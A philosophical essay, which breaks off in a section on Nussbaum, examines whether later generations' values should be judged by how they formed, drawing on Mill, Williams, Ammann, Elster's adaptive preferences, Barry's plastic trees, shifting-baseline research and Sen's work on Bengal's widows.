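# Judging a Later Generation's Values by How They Were Formed

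## What it means to judge values by how they were formed

Moral attitudes change from one generation to the next. In a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Regina Rini (2015) gives the example of temperance, which was a moral crusade in the United States a century ago and has since almost disappeared. Majority opinion on interracial and same-sex relationships reversed within a single lifetime. If the pattern holds, people a hundred years from now will have some values that most people alive today would reject. (A *value* here is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is good, right or worth having, as opposed to a passing want.) Anyone whose decisions will still affect people then, such as someone drafting a constitution or endowing a trust, has to decide how much those later values should count.

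Suppose the founders of a town are writing a charter that will be very hard to amend later. They value privacy, but they have good reason to think their great-grandchildren will sincerely consider it worthless, perhaps a little shameful, and will want to make everyone's letters and medical records public. The founders can use the charter to forbid this, or they can leave their great-grandchildren free to do it.

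The founders could use a *content-based test*, which rates a value by what it approves or demands. They might reason that exposing people's records is bad, so the charter should forbid it. They could instead use a *process-based test*, which rates a value by how it formed, whatever the value is. They would then ask how their great-grandchildren will come to their views. The town might argue about privacy for forty years and try living both ways, or the police might punish concealment until nobody wants to conceal anything.

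Judging values by how they were formed is attractive because a generation that judges another's values by their content tends to end up with the answer it started with. John Stuart Mill complained in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* that most moralists teach that things are right "because we feel them to be so". People who disagree about privacy can still agree that a beating gives no reason to accept either view. But a test based purely on process gives no grounds for objecting to a cruel value that someone reached freely and knowingly.

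When a value passes the test, the usual conclusion is *deference*, or giving the later generation's values weight against one's own when deciding what to leave, fix or forbid. When it fails, the conclusion is *discounting*, or giving the value less weight because of its origin.

### Two grounds for deference

A good process can earn deference in two ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

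On the evidential ground, a good process makes the resulting value more likely to be right. Mill gave the classic argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), writing about opinions in general, including accepted moral doctrines. He argued that human judgment is worth relying on only because people can correct their mistakes through experience and through discussion that brings out what the experience means. So a person may rely on an opinion only while the means of correcting it are available. An opinion earns some trust by surviving open attack, so one that the law shields from attack has earned none, even if it is true, because nobody has had the chance to find out.

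In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams applied a version of this idea to ethics, though he was more cautious about whether there is a truth to find. If scientists come to agree, we can explain their agreement as the discovery of a truth only if nobody forced it on them. Agreement about how to live would also have to be unforced, and it would have to rest on people's basic desires and interests. Williams imagined Martians who threaten to destroy the planet unless human beings settle on one form of ethical life. People might well do so within a couple of generations, but the threat would explain their agreement, and an observer would learn nothing from it about whether that way of life was good.

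Williams then added that to keep the agreement going, the Martians would have to keep people terrified, destroy their ability to reflect, or give them a myth that justified the arrangement. If the system still ran well without any of these, the Martians would have given humanity a satisfactory way of life after all. It would be satisfactory because people could live in it stably and reflectively, regardless of the original threat. So a bad origin removes one reason to trust a value but doesn't prove it wrong, and later scrutiny can sometimes supply a different reason to trust it.

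If we judge values by how they were formed out of respect for the people who hold them, a good process matters because it makes a value the holder's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by motives that are one's own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". Autonomy in this sense is a barrier to paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. A person can therefore have a claim to live by a value even if it is mistaken, provided it really is their own.

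Either of the two grounds can hold without the other. If the great-grandchildren debate privacy freely for decades, but no record survives of what governments and blackmailers once did with other people's letters, their conclusion will be their own, but it will be poor evidence about privacy. The reverse could happen with gene editing, which Rini suggests might one day adjust how the brain responds to chemicals that affect a person's readiness to trust, or preference for members of the same ethnic group. If a less tribal outlook is the better one, a generation with edited genes might reliably get that matter right. But its members might also see their ancestors' thumbprint on their moral scale, as Rini puts it, and resent it.

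These grounds have different practical consequences. If the founders think their great-grandchildren will be better placed to judge, they have a reason to doubt their own attachment to privacy now. If they think only that the value will be their great-grandchildren's own, they have a reason to leave the clause out of the charter even while believing that their great-grandchildren are mistaken. The evidential ground also assumes that there are moral facts, which is disputed. If there are none, it supports only the more modest claim that better-informed people make fewer errors about the nonmoral facts on which their values rest.

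### The candidate tests

Philosophers have proposed several process-based tests, and most worked-out accounts combine more than one. A value passes the test of *reflective endorsement* if its holder, after thinking about it, approves of having it. *Absence of coercion and manipulation* requires that nobody produced the value by force, threat, or influence that bypasses the holder's judgment, though accounts differ on exactly what counts as manipulation. *Adequate options* means that the holder had other worthwhile ways of living to choose from. *Good information* means that the holder knew the relevant facts and had heard the serious objections. The last test, *the power to slow or reverse the change*, is whether the holder could have halted or redirected the process while the value was forming.

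Good information matters most if the aim is to learn from the later generation, and reflective endorsement matters most if the aim is to respect it, while coercion undermines both aims.

Reflective endorsement has been the most influential of the five, and it is also used well outside philosophy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, counts a changed view as genuine moral learning if the user has thought it through and feels that it "authentically represents their values". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known weakness of this approach. If oppression has shaped what a person wants, it may also have shaped the judgments by which that person approves of those wants. Checking those judgments takes a further judgment, which oppression may have shaped too, and so on. Andrews Reath, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*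 (1998), describes one reply, which is that a person can stop reflecting without being arbitrary once more reflection would only confirm the result. Another reply adds a requirement about where the reflection itself came from. This is a *historical condition*, meaning a requirement on a value's past in addition to the holder's present attitude to it. The regress gives a fairly strong reason to add one, because someone whose judgment has been distorted may still be confident that further thought would confirm what they already believe.

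The other tests can't be reduced to one either. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, asks what autonomy adds to a person's well-being, leaving respect aside, and describes cases in which someone passes one test but fails another. A manipulator might control someone with excellent powers of reflection by steering those powers. Coercion may leave the same powers untouched and still subject the person to another's will. In an example Wall takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and he may reason perfectly well, but he can hardly lead a life on his own terms. Bad luck can limit a person's autonomy as an oppressor can, so anyone who looks only for a culprit will miss some of the damage. Philosophers also disagree about whether a good process is ever enough for autonomy, as *content-neutral* accounts hold, or whether an autonomous person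 must also hold certain values or have certain real options, as *substantive* accounts hold.

### Ammann's two jazz lovers

Nora Ammann, who writes on aligning AI systems with human values, has tried to say what separates acceptable from unacceptable changes of value. In *Premise one*, the opening argument of a series of essays, Ammann (2023) argues that values are malleable because people meet situations they have never considered and have to form new standards to deal with them. Ammann then compares two people who start out indifferent to jazz and end up loving it.

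Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who adores the music, and is so bored that he sleeps through parts of it. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles at first to pay attention, then gradually comes to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs on its members until they love jazz too.

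Daniel and Elsa end up with the same value, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann proposes that the problem lies in *self-determination*, which covers both how far a person directed the change and how far they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel acted on what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that rests on a partial grasp of a good the person cannot yet fully appreciate. He could have quit any evening. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then exploited her psychology and wore away her ability to direct the change.

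Ammann says that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some cases have features of both Daniel's story and Elsa's, such as that of a listener whom a recommender system has fed jazz videos. Ammann also says that self-determination does not settle every question about legitimate change, and that the account still needs to be tested on parenting and education.

A further difficulty is that the power to turn back cannot be strictly necessary, because people sometimes choose to give it up. Wall observes that making binding commitments is one important way of living on one's own terms, and an equal marriage closes off options without undermining anyone's autonomy. Another difficulty is that jazz is harmless. Hardly anyone minds whether Elsa likes it, which keeps attention on the process, as Ammann intends. If Daniel had patiently taught himself contempt for foreigners instead, the process would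 look much less reassuring, and many people would rather live next door to someone whom a cult had drilled in kindness. The example shows that process matters when content is held equal, but leaves open how much it matters when content differs.

### Discounting a value and overriding its holder

Suppose we conclude that Elsa's love of jazz gives other people no evidence about the merits of jazz, and is scarcely her own. Her neighbours may then discount it, for example by giving her enthusiasm less weight than Daniel's when the town decides whether to build a concert hall. But this conclusion doesn't entitle them to confiscate her records, let alone put her through a second conversion to reverse the first. *Overriding* a holder means stopping the person from acting on a value, or changing the value against the person's will, and it needs its own justification.

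Part of the reason is that a person can lack autonomy in one area and have it everywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous people in general even if some of them cannot control this one habit. Likewise, Elsa can hold a tainted value and still have the same standing as other adults.

Mill's treatment of the Mormons shows that someone can condemn a value without wanting to suppress it. He thought polygamy riveted the chains of half the community. But he reported that many people in Britain said it would be right to send an expedition and make the Mormons conform by force, and he called this kind of talk "the language of downright persecution". He also worried more generally that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". That argument does not cover conduct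 that injures other people. In the town, opening everyone's records would expose residents who still wanted to keep theirs closed. The founders could protect those residents on grounds of harm, without any theory of how the majority formed its opinion.

Interference can also go wrong by preventing change. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. The point also applies to human institutions. Ammann argues that a society that systematically kept people from pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, even if it never planted any beliefs. For instance, if the founders banned every book that criticises privacy, their great-grandchildren would probably agree with them, but on Mill's reasoning that agreement would give the founders'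 view no support.

Williams concluded that the living should not try to seal determinate values into remote generations. He thought that doing so with confidence would require a conviction that one's values were objective, which he considered misguided. People who do believe in objective values can resist this step, but they still have Mill's reason for leaving inquiry open. Rini adds that today's moral attitudes may already reflect the interests of the powerful, and that the powerful would probably control any technology that fixed those attitudes in place. But Rini also points out that projects such as ending racism take several generations, so there is a case for giving later people a head start.

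### From one person to a generation

Daniel remembers being bored by jazz, so he can say whether those weeks of listening taught him to hear more in the music or merely wore him down. The great-grandchildren cannot make a similar comparison about privacy, because none of them ever prized it.

Ammann distinguishes *replacing* a value from *developing* a new one alongside the old ones and from *refining* one a person already has. Someone who comes to see animals as morally important and gives up meat, for example, has replaced a value. Children often don't replace values, because on many questions, such as politics or marriage, they haven't formed any yet. So a town can go from valuing privacy to valuing openness over a century without any resident giving up one for the other.

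Several of the tests work less well when applied to a later generation. Reflective endorsement becomes easy to pass, since people who have known only one way of life will often approve of it. The power to slow or reverse the change may have belonged to their grandparents, who are now dead. Instead of comparing a person's values with their earlier ones, we have to compare them with a *baseline*, the course that people's values would have taken without the influence in question, and for a whole society that course is largely guesswork.

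Upbringing makes the guesswork worse, because no child grows up without influence to serve as a baseline. Mill noted that society has absolute power over its members throughout their childhood, and that each generation controls the training and circumstances of the next. Reath sensibly concludes that autonomy cannot require people to create their values from nothing, only to be able to assess and revise the ones they have. When a reader asked where ordinary teaching ends and interference begins, Rini suggested that the effects of teaching are comparatively small and that people have already accepted them, whereas new technologies may prove more powerful. Another commenter replied that universal schooling and telecommunications had already transformed how people pass on their ethics. That reply is fair, because the size of an effect does not by itself separate education from indoctrination.

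A more promising distinction is between upbringings that leave children able to question what they have learned and upbringings that do not. Williams came close to this. He accepted that parents will try to pass on their own values to their children, and proposed that remoter generations should get resources, knowledge and the practice of free inquiry. He conceded that even this is not neutral, because a society built around free inquiry rules out some ways of life, possibly including some of the best. The town's founders prize privacy largely because their parents and schools taught them to, so a test that discounted every value that came from an upbringing would discount theirs as well as their great-grandchildren's.

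## Elster's fox, Barry's plastic trees and wanting only what is available

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes, so he decides they are sour and walks away. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes*, used this story to argue against utilitarianism, which he took to be the view that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian official sharing out the grapes would find that the fox doesn't want any and conclude that he loses nothing by going without. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for denying him any.

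Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences*, meaning preferences shaped by the limits of what was available. A later generation could easily have them, because its predecessors may have used up or forbidden something it would otherwise have wanted. Its contentment may then look like proof that they did no harm.

### How the fox comes to dislike the grapes

The fox wants the grapes, jumps and falls short. Wanting grapes he can't get is unpleasant, and this discomfort leads him to stop wanting them. Elster draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people have a drive to reduce this sort of inner tension. The fox's tastes change without his deciding to change them, or "behind my back", as Elster puts it, and afterwards he sincerely has no interest in grapes.

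Because the process is a drive and not a plan, it tends to be crude. People usually run down what they can't have instead of learning to think better of what they do have. They also tend to overshoot, and end up wanting less than they could get. The process can affect lasting standards as well as tastes like the fox's. Elster cites the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers came to glorify them because they had to submit anyway. Elster thinks that the rulers benefited from this but rarely planned it, and that the subjects adapted because constant frustration would have been unbearable.

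Other processes also bring people's wants into line with their circumstances, and Elster distinguishes them from the fox's. One is learning. A farm labourer who never wanted to leave the countryside might move to a city and come to prefer it, either because he found out what city life offers or because he just got used to it. Elster suggests imagining that he is sent back. If he learned something, he will still prefer the city, but if he merely adapted, his old preference will return with his old surroundings. Elster admits that this is only a rough guide, since an addiction can be hard to reverse too. Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, asks about a farmer who has worked in the city and goes home full of nostalgia, and who could be either well informed or hooked on the countryside.

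In *precommitment*, a person limits their own options to protect something they already want. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They set up the barrier because they love each other, whereas the fox dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them. Elster notes that precommitment can turn into something like the fox's case, since a couple who married to protect their love may, years later, love each other only because they can't leave.

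*Character planning* is the deliberate version of what happens to the fox. Someone notices that they are frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what they want, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers have recommended. Elster's example is a man in an imperfect marriage, who might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him or cultivate an appreciation of the one who accepted him. Either way he becomes more content, but he is likely to have chosen this only in the second case. Elster thinks observers can usually tell the two apart only by looking at how the want formed, so examining the finished preference is not enough.

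### Contented villagers and frustrated workers

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain, which he dates from 1750 to 1850, so it covers several generations. He supposes that pre-industrial villagers preferred village life to every other possibility. Industrial workers would hate to go back, but they want a richer society than the one they have, so they are less satisfied overall than the villagers were.

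A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to conclude that industrialisation made things worse. A utilitarian who works only with each person's rankings can't reach a conclusion, because the villagers rank the village higher and the workers rank the factory town higher. Elster rejects both results. In his view the workers have been freed from wanting only what was within reach, and this gain in autonomy can outweigh some loss of satisfaction. He says we would not solve social problems by handing out huge doses of tranquillisers, and we should not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting.

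The example is persuasive only if the villagers were like the fox. Elster stipulates how satisfied everyone was, but he gives little evidence that the villagers had given anything up. They may have just liked their lives. The workers' frustration also does not prove that their wants were their own, because Elster concedes that chasing ever more goods can eventually become an addiction. Mongin also argues that the comparison works only if the villagers have an opinion about industrial society, and it is hard to see how they could have formed one about something that did not yet exist.

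### Elster's conditions and Colburn's repair

Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, but he gives conditions that help to rule out adaptation. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that they are also free not to do it, then necessity cannot have produced the want. Someone who goes to church in a place where attendance is optional meets this condition. There is also some reason to trust the wants of people who want many things they can't have, because their wants evidently do not adapt to their circumstances.

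Elster also proposes, more tentatively, a condition on how preferences may change when options change. For any two things x and y, a person who strictly prefers x to y under one set of options should not strictly prefer y to x under another. When the fox gives up on grapes, for instance, he has no reason to change his mind about whether raspberries are better than strawberries. The condition does allow a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference.

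Elster describes a man who, while free, would rather be a free civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still thinking both better than being a guard, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

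Elster's conditions can conflict. As Mongin points out, the industrial workers seem autonomous because they want more than they have, but their move from village to factory town reverses a strict preference, which Elster's other condition forbids. The labourer who learns to prefer the city would also violate that condition, although Elster has no objection to learning. A reversed preference is therefore a reason to look into someone's history, but it can't settle whether the new preference is autonomous.

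The political philosopher Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster never properly explained why. Colburn's answer is that adaptive preferences are under *covert influence*, meaning that the person could not know what explains the preference and still hold it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour. A Stoic who has trained himself not to want riches can know why he doesn't want them and still not want them. This gives Colburn a principle for separating adaptation from character planning, where Elster mostly had to rely on examples.

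This is an improvement, partly because an observer could tell people where their preference came from and see whether they keep it. The results would still need careful interpretation, because some people will refuse to believe the explanation and others will have found new reasons for a preference that began as sour grapes.

### People who never wanted the grapes

Brian Barry, another political philosopher, asked in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997) what the present generation has a duty to sustain. He rejected an obvious answer, later people's ability to satisfy their wants, because wants are too easy to change. People might learn to be happy in a wholly artificial landscape of astroturf, plastic trees and singing electronic birds. Barry wrote that we could not help believing that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" if they didn't miss the real things.

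The philosopher Danielle Zwarthoed (2016), in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, describes this world in more detail and stipulates that nothing else is wrong with it. Earlier generations have wiped out all nonhuman life, perhaps while making human life more comfortable. Machines now stabilise the soil and absorb carbon, and factories make synthetic protein. Everyone is at least as well off as the middle and upper classes of Western countries are today. People cannot bring the trees and birds back, and they do not mind. Barry finds such a prospect horrifying, but Zwarthoed also quotes Martin Krieger, who asked in 1973 what was wrong with plastic trees and guessed that there was "very little wrong with them".

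Like Elster's fox, the people in Barry's example want only what they can have. But the fox had wanted grapes, and he stopped wanting them to relieve his frustration at not getting them. Barry's people grew up without living trees and never wanted any, so they had no frustration to relieve.

The preferences of people who grow up with plastic trees therefore don't count as adaptive under Elster's conditions. These people are free to walk in the plastic wood or stay at home. They may want plenty of things they can't have, such as a longer life or a house on Mars, which suggests that their wants do not generally shrink to fit what is available. Their preferences never reversed, because they have had the same options all their lives. Extending the condition to treat them and their ancestors as one long-lived person wouldn't change the result. That person used to prefer living trees and now doesn't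 care, and Elster allows a preference to fade into indifference.

Elster says there are grounds for suspicion when people have few options, and when what they like best happens to be what they have. That might make us wonder about Barry's people, but it applies to us as well, since hardly anyone alive today misses the woolly mammoth.

Barry's people pass Colburn's test too. They can read in any history book that they are content with plastic trees because they grew up with them, and stay content, much as people today know that they love certain foods because their parents cooked them. If a government had hidden the extinction from them, they would not know the explanation, but they would fail the test only if learning it would end their contentment.

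### What fishers and children take to be normal

Research on *shifting baselines* suggests that something like Barry's story already happens on a small scale. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the problem in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists in his field treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level and measures later losses from there. A long decline can then look like a series of small ones.

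Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues looked for the same pattern by interviewing 108 Mexican fishers from three generations (*Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, 2005). The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young ones had on theirs. Part of the gap must come from age alone, since older fishers have had more time to see a species disappear and more chances of a record catch. Even so, the interviews suggest that much of what the old fishers knew had not reached the young ones.

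The psychologist Peter Kahn found a version of this among children in Houston, Texas. For *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community* (1995), he and Batya Friedman interviewed 72 children in grades 1, 3 and 5 from a poor neighbourhood about nature and environmental problems. Most of the children thought it was wrong to pollute a waterway. But Kahn reported that many who understood what air pollution was did not think Houston had any, although it was one of the most polluted cities in the country. He proposed that people take the environment of their childhood as normal and judge later damage against it, and he called this environmental generational amnesia.

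The Houston interviews fit that idea but could not establish it. Kahn and Friedman interviewed each child once, with no earlier generation for comparison, and a six-year-old may fail to recognise pollution for many reasons. The children also seem to have had quite ordinary values. They disapproved of pollution but didn't realise they were living in it. The young fishers may likewise care about fish as much as their grandfathers did, and be wrong only about how many there used to be.

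These are mistakes about the facts, and better information could correct them. An air-quality chart might be enough to worry a child in Houston. Barry's people are a harder case because they may have all the information and still not care. Whether people could become so indifferent is uncertain. According to Zwarthoed, some evolutionary theorists think people are innately attracted to living things, but the evidence so far better supports innate fears of them, and there is also evidence that a liking for nature depends on culture and education. That makes Barry's story at least psychologically possible.

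### Asking people who have known both

Elster suggests giving more weight to the preferences of people who have experienced both alternatives. In Barry's world, those people would be the generation that grew up among living trees and then spent decades among plastic ones. Their descendants' contentment would be much less alarming if that generation had preferred the plastic trees, and more alarming if it had grieved for the living ones for the rest of its life.

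But they might grieve only because they grew up with living trees, like Mongin's nostalgic farmer. To find out, we would have to let people who grew up in each setting spend long periods in the other, and see which changes of mind lasted. Elster considers a policy of experiments like this, but he worries that people who had spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would have less substance as persons, even though their choices would be better informed. The comparison also requires some living forest, so anyone who thinks later people should settle the question for themselves has a reason to leave them some forest.

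The alternative is to add a condition about the content of the values, and say that a human life without living nature is missing something, however people feel about it. Clark (2020) notes that many people find it obvious that there is something deplorable about leaving such a world to our children. Their certainty is weak evidence, though, because they all grew up with trees.

Barry was reluctant to go this far. He considered requiring each generation to pass on the chance to live what it considers a good life, but rejected this as presumptuous because later people should be able to form their own ideas about how to live. He preferred to leave them conditions that would support a wide range of such ideas. Yet he also insisted that they must be able to live in a world where nature is not entirely subordinate to consumer satisfaction. That looks like a content condition, although Barry could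 reply that he was only keeping an option open.

But destroying one option may make others possible. In Zwarthoed's example, a world has lost the golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird, but gained a vaccine against the common cold. Counting options can't show that this world is poorer, and if we value options only by how much people like the best one, we are again judging by whether wants are satisfied. Zwarthoed turns instead to Joseph Raz, whose man in the pit lacked adequate options. For Raz, an adequate range must be varied enough for people to use all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining, feeling affection and thinking. This standard doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so people can't meet it by adapting their wants.

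Zwarthoed argues that adequate options must let people develop their capacities fully if they choose, and that living things may be necessary for that. She concedes that the plastic world seems at first to offer adequate options, since people there can exercise in gyms, play computer games and study mathematics. But in one experiment she cites, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors. Other researchers think that the variety of the natural world helps children learn to classify, solve problems and handle their emotions.

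The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from people whose world contains nature. Zwarthoed acknowledges that the restful effect may depend on already liking natural places, in which case Barry's people would not feel it. She also acknowledges that designers might reproduce the effect artificially. So Raz's standard is the right kind of test for a generation that has never known the alternative, but nobody yet knows whether the plastic world would fail it.

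### Whether adaptation is the fault

Some philosophers think Elster judged adaptation too harshly. In his 1983 book, also called *Sour Grapes*, the chapter based on his essay opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends with the question of whether the fox did better to scorn the grapes than to complain. Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), in effect answers yes. He argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. A dancer who injures her knee, loses interest in performing and comes to love teaching has adapted to what is available. It would be strange to tell her that her love of teaching is defective, or that she should go on longing for the stage.

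One reply is that adaptation can also corrupt the reflection. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* traces the error to people changing the meaning of their own reasons. Someone who always thought a worthwhile job was one with influence might, after missing a promotion, start using "worthwhile" to mean a job that leaves the evenings free. If he then asks himself whether his present job is worthwhile, he will find that it is. This clearly happens, but the reply doesn't apply to the dancer, who can say in her old vocabulary exactly what she lost.

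Barry's people would probably pass Bruckner's test, and perhaps they should, since they gain nothing by longing for living trees they can't have. But Bruckner asks which preferences it makes sense for a person to act on, not what earlier people were entitled to take away. If a careless driver had injured the dancer's knee, her later happiness as a teacher wouldn't excuse the driver.

Dale Dorsey raises a deeper objection. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. His view has much in its favor. The dancer and the prisoner who came to admire the guards both adapted, but only the prisoner's change of heart is disturbing. The difference seems to lie in what he came to admire, or in what the camp did to him.

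Elster's original argument still largely holds, because it does not depend on the fox's preference being defective. The official who withheld the grapes wanted to use the fox's indifference as a justification, but withholding them produced that indifference, so it cannot justify the withholding, however healthy it may be. Similarly, the people who destroy the forests can't cite their descendants' contentment as evidence that they did nothing wrong, since any contentment would have followed from what they did. That contentment is not proof of damage either.

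David Enoch makes a narrower claim about adaptive preferences themselves. He argues that they are less than autonomous if injustice helped to cause them. This partly concedes Dorsey's point, because Enoch objects to the injustice rather than, like Elster, to the adaptation, but he still judges a preference by where it came from. His test fits the prisoner well, and it may fit the deprived women whom Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader discuss, because we can recognise the injustice in those cases without first asking how content anyone is. It is much less help with the plastic trees. Barry thought it unjust to leave later people worse off in ways they never chose, but he and Krieger disagree about whether people without trees are worse off. We would have to settle that before we could apply Enoch's test to people who do not miss the trees.

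## Bengal's widows and the values of the deprived

In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, investigators asked widows and widowers in India about their health. Nearly half of the widowers (48.5 per cent) said they were "ill" or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. The economist Amartya Sen used these figures to argue that we should not measure people's well-being by how satisfied they say they are. The philosopher Jessica Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, repeats the figures and adds that the widows had more malnutrition and related health problems than the widowers. The figures probably come from a survey of an area near Calcutta, which Lal and Seal (1949) published in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*.

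An official who sent doctors wherever people complained most would send nearly all of them to the men. That would be the same mistake as withholding grapes from Elster's fox because he no longer wants any, but with higher stakes. The case is easier to judge than Barry's plastic trees, because hardly anyone doubts that a malnourished person is missing something.

### What the widows' answers can show

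The survey shows that widows and widowers gave very different answers, but not why. Part of the gap may come from which men were still widowers. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, notes that Indian husbands are about six years older than their wives and that widowers remarry more often than widows. A healthy widower of forty could find another wife, so the men who remained widowers may have been unusually old or ill. The survey may also have included few widowers, since Begon gives the percentages without the number of people they are based on.

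The widows may also have known they were ill and kept quiet about it. Hossain (2024), in *Widowhood and its Associated Vulnerabilities in India*, reports that people who lose a spouse may face food insecurity and abuse, and that women are more vulnerable than men. A woman who depends on her in-laws for every meal has good reason not to complain to a stranger in front of them. If her answer reflects that caution, we learn nothing about her values from it.

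Later research gives Sen's reading mixed support. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their health with their diagnostic tests and found that they substantially underreported hypertension and lung disease. But people usually can't feel high blood pressure, so they may simply not have known they were ill. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used objective indicators of disability and illness to study how older people rated their own health, and found that the region where a woman lived generally affected her rating. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, people in Kerala reported 294 illnesses per thousand in 2018, against 79 in India as a whole, although Keralites live longer than most Indians.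 They may expect better health, but Kerala also has an older population and more doctors to diagnose illness.

The most direct test, *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), went against Sen. Jyani, Prinja and colleagues asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to imagine living for ten years in a described state of ill health, and then to say how many of those years they would give up to be perfectly healthy. If people in hardship learned to mind illness less, poorer people should have given up fewer years. The researchers found differences by age, religion and home state, among other factors, but reported none by sex, wealth or education. People who were ill themselves rated the same state as worse than healthy people did, the opposite of what we would expect if they had adapted to illness.

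This is good evidence that poor Indians do not care less about health. It is weaker evidence about the widows, because a woman could judge a described illness exactly as a rich man would and still not recognise her own exhaustion as illness. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, accepts that adaptation is real but quotes the development researcher David Clark, who found only "limited support" for it in the available evidence. The 1944 figures are therefore best used to illustrate how people's satisfaction could fail to reflect their health, since they can't show how often this happens.

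### Sen on satisfaction and deprivation

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on the survey. It starts from how people cope with hardship that they expect to last. They may be used to inequality, or not know that things could be different. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this saves them from constant disappointment. So the longer a deprivation lasts, the less it may show up in any measure of happiness or satisfied desire. Yet an underfed person is still deprived, Sen writes, "no matter what the utility metrics say".

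He proposes looking instead at a person's *functionings* and *capabilities*. Functionings are the things the person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or able to read, and capabilities are the functionings the person is able to achieve. A woman who fasts may eat as little as a woman who starves, but only the woman who fasts has the capability to be well fed.

Some scholars had objected that the idea of personal welfare doesn't fit a society like rural India, where a woman asked about her own welfare may find the question unintelligible, or answer by describing how her family is doing. Sen replied that great inequalities often last "by making allies out of the deprived". If a woman never thinks about her own share, that helps keep it small, so her lack of protest is no evidence that it is fair. He also distinguished a person's well-being from their *agency*, meaning their pursuit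 of whatever goals they have. A mother who gives away her food may be achieving what she wants while her health gets worse.

Sen's account of the household explains how such attitudes can pass from one generation to the next. Family members gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over who gets what. Other things being equal, a woman who gives little weight to her own well-being gets a worse deal. She may then have less schooling and less chance to earn, which weakens her position the next time the family divides anything. Sen thinks these disadvantages can carry over to later generations, so a daughter may inherit both her mother's low expectations and the conditions that produced them.

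The cycle can break. Sen cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most of them had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it, and many thought women should have an income of their own. But earning money didn't always change how women saw their work. Maria Mies found that women in Narsapur who made lace at home for the world market regarded it as a spare-time activity, not real work. Neither study can rule out that women who were already more independent were more likely to take outside jobs. Still, together they make it plausible that what women think they deserve depends partly on circumstances other people control.

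Sen concludes from this that satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure. He does not call the widows' values defective, and his argument leaves open whether anyone should discount them.

### Nussbaum's villagers and the list of capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum was willing to discount the values of the deprived. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh she talked to women who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and did not think this was bad. According to Terlazzo (2014) in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Nussbaum put this down to its "being the only way that they had known". Other women she discusses accept that they should get less education and health care than men.

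Like the people in Barry's example, these women may never have wanted what they lack, so Elster's account of frustrated desire doesn't describe them. Nussbaum thinks his account is also too broad. A child who wants to fly like a bird does well to give up the wish, whether or not he does so consciously. She argues that we need to know which goods people have a right to expect in order to tell the child apart from the villagers.

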